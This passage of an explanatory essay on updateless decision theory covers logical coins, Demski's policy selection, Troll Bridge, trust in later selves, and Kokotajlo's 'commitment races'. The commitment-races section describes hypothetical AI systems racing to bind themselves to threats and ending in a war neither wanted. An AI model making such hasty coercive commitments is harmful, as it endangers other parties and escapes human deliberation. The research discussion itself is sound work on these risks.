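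Impossible worlds handle this case better because each world is only a list of sentences, which the agent can keep after ruling the world out. In a ten-world model of the digit, the five worlds with an odd digit have a total weight of 0.5 until the agent rules them out. If the agent keeps the lists and the old weights, it can still calculate that paying was worth $4,950. The modeller must specify in each list whether the agent would pay if asked, because arithmetic does not determine what happens in a world that violates it. Elga and Rayo's Watson could not do this calculation, because he updates every row of his table on each result and keeps no record of the old credences.

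Lipman's method can only redescribe the choice. If an agent pays after learning that the digit is even, it appears to prefer losing $100 to losing nothing. An observer could explain this by adding a state where the digit is even and the $10,000 arrives anyway, but this makes the agent look confused when it may understand its position.

Halpern and Pass's model can rank the policies correctly in advance, because it can include states in which the digit is odd, and its complexity function can identify the programs that pay when asked. But if the agent could choose a program again after learning that the digit is even, it would give those states no weight and choose a program that refuses to pay.

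A logical inductor's price for "the digit is odd" goes to zero once the theorem prover proves that the digit is even. Its prices for what would happen if the digit were odd then become unreliable, like its prices for actions the agent never takes. Garrabrant adds that a logical inductor has no Bayesian starting point the agent could return to. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes an attempt to build one from uncertainty about which logical theory is correct, but this turned out to be different from uncertainty about what a computation will return.

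### A short run, then a long one

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski (2017) uses a logical inductor's early prices to choose a policy. An agent with time to run the inductor until day n first runs it until an earlier day, f(n). It uses the prices on that day to estimate the expected utility of each policy on a list, and picks the one with the highest estimate. Each policy is a program that takes the prices on day n and returns an action. The agent then runs the inductor until day n and follows the chosen policy.

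A policy can be as simple as "take the action with the highest expected utility on day n", which makes the action depend entirely on the longer run. It can also limit the influence of the longer run, as "pay if asked" does. If the inductor hasn't settled the logical coin by day f(n), its price for "odd" should be near 50 cents, so the agent chooses "pay if asked". It then pays even if the longer run proves that the digit is even.

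The agent occasionally tries a policy at random to learn what happens when it follows policies that look bad. The list of policies also has to grow slowly. With too many new policies, the inductor would usually have overestimated the value of the one with the highest estimate, much like the winner's curse in an auction. If the list grows slowly enough, traders can profit from such errors and correct them.

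Policy selection also handles Gary Drescher's *Agent Simulates Predictor* problem, which uses the two boxes from Skyrms's example. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box holding $1,000. Here the agent has more computing power than the predictor, so it can run the predictor's program and find out what is in the opaque box. Whatever it finds, taking both boxes brings an extra $1,000. The predictor can't run the agent's whole program, but it can work out that such an agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets only $1,000, apparently because of its extra computing power.

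*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* examines two versions of Newcomb's problem in which both the agent and the predictor search for proofs. In the first, the agent reasons in standard set theory and the predictor in Peano arithmetic. Set theory can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. The agent can therefore prove that the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the box exactly when the agent leaves the $1,000, so it leaves the $1,000 and gets the $1,000,000. In the second version, the agent uses Peano arithmetic and the predictor uses set theory. The agent can still run the predictor's program, but it can't prove that the predictor's theory is sound, so it can't connect the prediction to its own choice. It takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

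In Demski's version, both sides use logical inductors, and the predictor runs its inductor for less time than the agent does. If the agent chooses its policy early enough, the predictor has time to work out that policy. On day f(n), the agent doesn't yet know what the predictor will do, so it can still see that a policy of leaving the $1,000 makes a full box more likely. It chooses that policy and gets $1,000,000. If the predictor fills the box whenever the agent is at least 95 percent likely to leave the $1,000, the agent can do slightly better by taking both boxes just under 5 percent of the time, for an average of almost $1,000,050.

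The discussion *Looking for Recommendations RE UDT vs. bounded computation / meta-reasoning / opportunity cost?* starts from the objection that updateless decision theory neglects how long to think before acting. The reply separates choosing a policy from carrying it out. The agent should think for as long as its resources allow, but should choose how to use its conclusions as early as it sensibly can. To an agent that has already proved what the predictor will do, the prediction is a fact that no policy seems able to change.

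### When the first run should end

Suppose a logical inductor's prices are unreliable until about day 20, the two-box predictor stops computing on day 100, and the inductor settles the logical coin on day 1,000.

| First run ends | Two boxes | Logical coin |
|---|---|---|
| Day 5 | Policy could be anything | Policy could be anything |
| Day 50 | Leaves the $1,000 and gets $1,000,000 | Pays, worth $4,950 in advance |
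| Day 500 | Takes both and gets $1,000 | Pays, worth $4,950 in advance |
| Day 5,000 | Takes both and gets $1,000 | Refuses, worth $0 |

If the first run is too short, the agent's beliefs are poor, perhaps so poor that it picks a policy of ignoring everything it learns later. If the first run is too long, the agent already knows the facts it needed to ignore, and its policy can no longer influence the prediction. Day 50 works here, but the agent would have to know all three dates to choose it. Finding the dates takes computation, which might reveal the facts the agent is trying not to act on.

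Demski offers no principled way to choose f and calls policy selection a "dirty hack", though one that solves more problems than any other he knows of. A slower-growing f preserves the agent's influence in more cases, but the agent takes longer to reach sensible policies. The guarantees hold only as n grows without limit, so they do not identify a good stopping time for any single decision.

One reader suggested adding another stage, in which an even shorter run decides how to use the short run. A reply argues that this only moves the problem to the earliest run, which has the worst beliefs and now decides the most. The reply calls the general problem "fundamentally unsolvable" because a market that has learned too little is chaotic, but more learning removes the agent's influence. It suggests studying which starting beliefs work well in practice.

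Sometimes no stopping time is early enough. In another of Demski's examples, someone builds an agent to plant flowers and runs it only if they can tell from its program that it would plant them. The agent dislikes planting but prefers it to never existing. If it can choose a policy before it knows that it exists, it chooses to plant. But if its starting facts include observations or axioms from which it can infer its own existence, it may already know on day f(n) that its builder ran it, and then planting looks like pure loss.

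### Troll Bridge

A good choice of f is possible in the problems so far, but in *Troll Bridge*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, the agent can go wrong whatever f is. The agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying put. If it crosses for a "dumb reason", such as an inconsistency in its own logic, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

The agent is certain of everything it can prove. It picks the option with the highest expected utility unless it is certain that it won't cross, in which case it crosses. This exception, the *chicken rule*, prevents the agent from proving in advance that it won't take some action. Without it, the agent could prove absurd consequences of taking that action, since anything follows from a false assumption, and then avoid the action because of them. The troll counts crossing under the chicken rule as dumb.

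Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose that B is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of B, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying.
3. It therefore didn't cross for the expected payoff, so it must have crossed under the chicken rule.
4. The troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
5. So if B is provable, B is true.

The agent can go through this argument itself. By Löb's theorem, if a theory such as Peano arithmetic proves "if B is provable, then B is true", it also proves B. The agent is then certain that the bridge will blow up if it crosses, so it does not cross.

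The agent refuses to cross even if the explosion would lower its utility by only 0.000001. Its inability to prove its own logic consistent might make caution about a large loss reasonable, but it doesn't explain avoiding such a small one. An agent with credence 0.99 that the bridge is safe should expect a utility of about 9.9 from crossing, but this agent is certain that crossing leads to an explosion. A logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, then find a proof that crossing leads to an explosion and stop.

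Some readers find the reasoning sane, since an agent that could prove its own consistency would be inconsistent. *Troll Bridge* responds with a comparison to chess. To judge whether a move is bad, a player has to work out its consequences without assuming that only an insane player would make it. Otherwise the player could avoid a good move merely because avoiding it makes it look insane.

With policy selection, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent's crossing results from picking a policy at random. Ending the first run earlier delays finding the proof, but f(n) has to keep growing for the agent's beliefs to improve, so the agent eventually finds the proof during that run. In Demski's sketch, even an agent that initially expects to cross safely ends up refusing to cross, except when it picks a policy at random.

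The failure is less certain than the rest of the theory, because Demski had not checked the proof in detail. One reader doubted it, asking what would happen if a trader with 90 percent of the market's wealth favored crossing. Demski expected this trader to lose its wealth as soon as the theorem prover began proving that crossing was bad. But this assumes that prices jump to certainty when a proof appears, and he conceded that the argument might fail if they move there quickly but not immediately.

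### Whether any agent can avoid the trade-off

Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that the trade-off is not limited to logical inductors. Any agent must decide, for each fact it might learn, whether to let its later actions depend on that fact. If it does, it can respond correctly to its situation, but others may be able to exploit how it responds. An agent that ignores the fact keeps its strategic advantage but may do something foolish.

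An agent that learns everything before deciding which facts to use still faces a trade-off. If its decision depends on what it has learned, someone else could predict that and exploit it. Otherwise, the agent is still acting on its earlier, poorer beliefs. Soto concludes that no rule can settle which facts to use without relying on the agent's starting beliefs. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the trade-off is usually severe, and Soto thinks almost all deliberation is probably safe.

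Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn a fact and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agrees. An agent committed to paying can compute the digit without losing anything. But the earlier self still has to decide how the agent should respond to each fact, and may decide badly.

Another reader proposed updating on the results of computations but not on observations. This agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. It pays when an ordinary coin lands the wrong way but refuses to pay when the digit is even, so it gives up the $4,950 in the logical case. The reader accepts this loss because logical coins seem rare and the alternative seems much messier. An agent that expected to face a logical coin could also build another agent that would pay.

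Soto doubts that the two kinds of information can be sharply separated, and worries that agents that ignore some logical facts could exploit agents that don't. An agent that builds another to pay on its behalf also has to decide to build it before it has thought much. Still, the proposal is attractive for an agent that mainly faces problems like the original digit case, where nobody's response depends on what the agent would do with the answer.

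The discussion also compares updateless choice with older theories of planning. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what it will do later and plans around it. It foresees that it will refuse to pay, so it never makes a plan it later breaks, but it also never gets the $10,000. A *resolute* chooser sticks to its original plan. A sophisticated chooser that could rewrite its own program before learning the digit would apparently turn itself into a resolute one.

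Soto thinks that open-minded updatelessness, which revises the starting credences after a discovery, does not remove the trade-off. A reader replied that if the agent knows specific reasons why keeping to an open-minded policy could be harmful, the theory itself can recommend abandoning the policy. Without such reasons, the reader thinks, expecting harm would be arbitrary.

### Racing to commit

The pressure to commit early is stronger when two agents predict each other. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose that if only one swerves, that driver loses 10 and the other gains 10. If both swerve, both get 0, and if both go straight, each loses 50. A driver with credence 0.9 that the other will swerve expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 from going straight and −1 from swerving. If both drivers start with this credence and commit immediately,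 both go straight and crash.

Kokotajlo (2019) worries in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that advanced AI systems could get into races of this kind. An agent that cares only about consequences tends to give in to commitments it knows about, so each agent wants to commit before it learns what the other has done. An agent can lose its advantage merely by working out what the other will probably do, regardless of which one acts first, so it has a reason to commit before it has thought very much.

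In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. They use slightly different standards for a fair division, so each regards the other's reasonable demand as bullying. When they meet years later, they fight a war that neither wanted.

One objection is that a capable agent would foresee this. Kokotajlo answers that it would weigh the benefits of further thought against the advantage of committing first, and might still commit much too soon. Another objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare in human society. Kokotajlo replies that software can bind itself more firmly than people can, because it can alter its own code. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem.

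*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, from April 2025, initially argued that an agent could avoid another agent's influence by not simulating it until after committing. Within days, its author found a potentially fatal flaw and retreated to the weaker claim that the proposed solution may keep the conflict from becoming a disaster if the two sides' commitments overlap only slightly.

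*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements research agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) considers both the benefits and dangers of commitments between AI systems. Two systems could cooperate if each commits to cooperating only with a system that has made the same commitment. They could also commit to incompatible demands. The agenda studies *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to how the parties bargain that leave everyone at least as well off as the original bargaining would have, however it would have gone. These could make a failed negotiation less damaging, but they don't determine how long an agent should think before making its demands.

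### Trusting a later self

A policy is of little use if the agent would rather rewrite it later. Demski and colleagues say that an agent *trusts* another agent, such as its own later self or a successor it builds, if it would not prefer to modify that agent, given the chance. If an agent computes the logical coin and then refuses to pay, its earlier self does not trust it, because the earlier self would have changed it into one that pays.

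There is a proof that an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers a policy that modifies itself. The proof assumes that payoffs depend only on what the agent does, not on how its program works. Any policy that modifies itself then has the same payoff as one that produces the same behaviour without the modification. The result covers the agent that pays in the logical coin problem, but not an agent whose host punishes it for computing, because that host responds to how the agent reaches its decision.

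Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because a realistic agent can't work out its whole policy in advance. They want a theorem that applies when the earlier agent can't predict exactly what the later one will do. Their theorem for the version that chooses each action separately covers this case, but it assumes that the agent's separate choices fit together and that the agent can estimate how good its best later action will be without knowing which action that is. They compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

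Neither theorem covers an agent with realistic uncertainty about logical facts. Demski and colleagues call such an agent's early beliefs "terrible", so doing what it would have committed to at the start may be a bad idea. They want the agent to act as though it had updated on a fact unless doing so would affect its payoff in other branches. Such an agent would use the computed digit in the digit case but would still pay in the logical coin case.

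It is also unclear what such an agent observes when it thinks. Demski and colleagues suggest treating its entire set of beliefs as the observation, but a logical inductor has no prices yet for sentences long enough to describe its own future price list. They report a construction by Eisenstat, *Bayesian logical induction*, that gives such sentences prices. If Q is a possible price list for day n, the new prices satisfy

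Crₙ₋₁(φ) = Σ_Q Crₙ₋₁(the prices on day n are Q) · Q(φ)

The present credence in φ then exactly equals the average of the next day's possible credences, whereas for an ordinary logical inductor the two only approach each other. The agent can treat each day's price list as an observation and define a policy that responds to it.

The equation alone doesn't guarantee sensible beliefs. An agent could satisfy it by being certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's, but it would then give credence zero to any change and see no value in any computation. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further requirements, such as that the expected sum of two quantities equal the sum of their expectations, would lead to a theorem about trust for agents that are unsure of logical facts.
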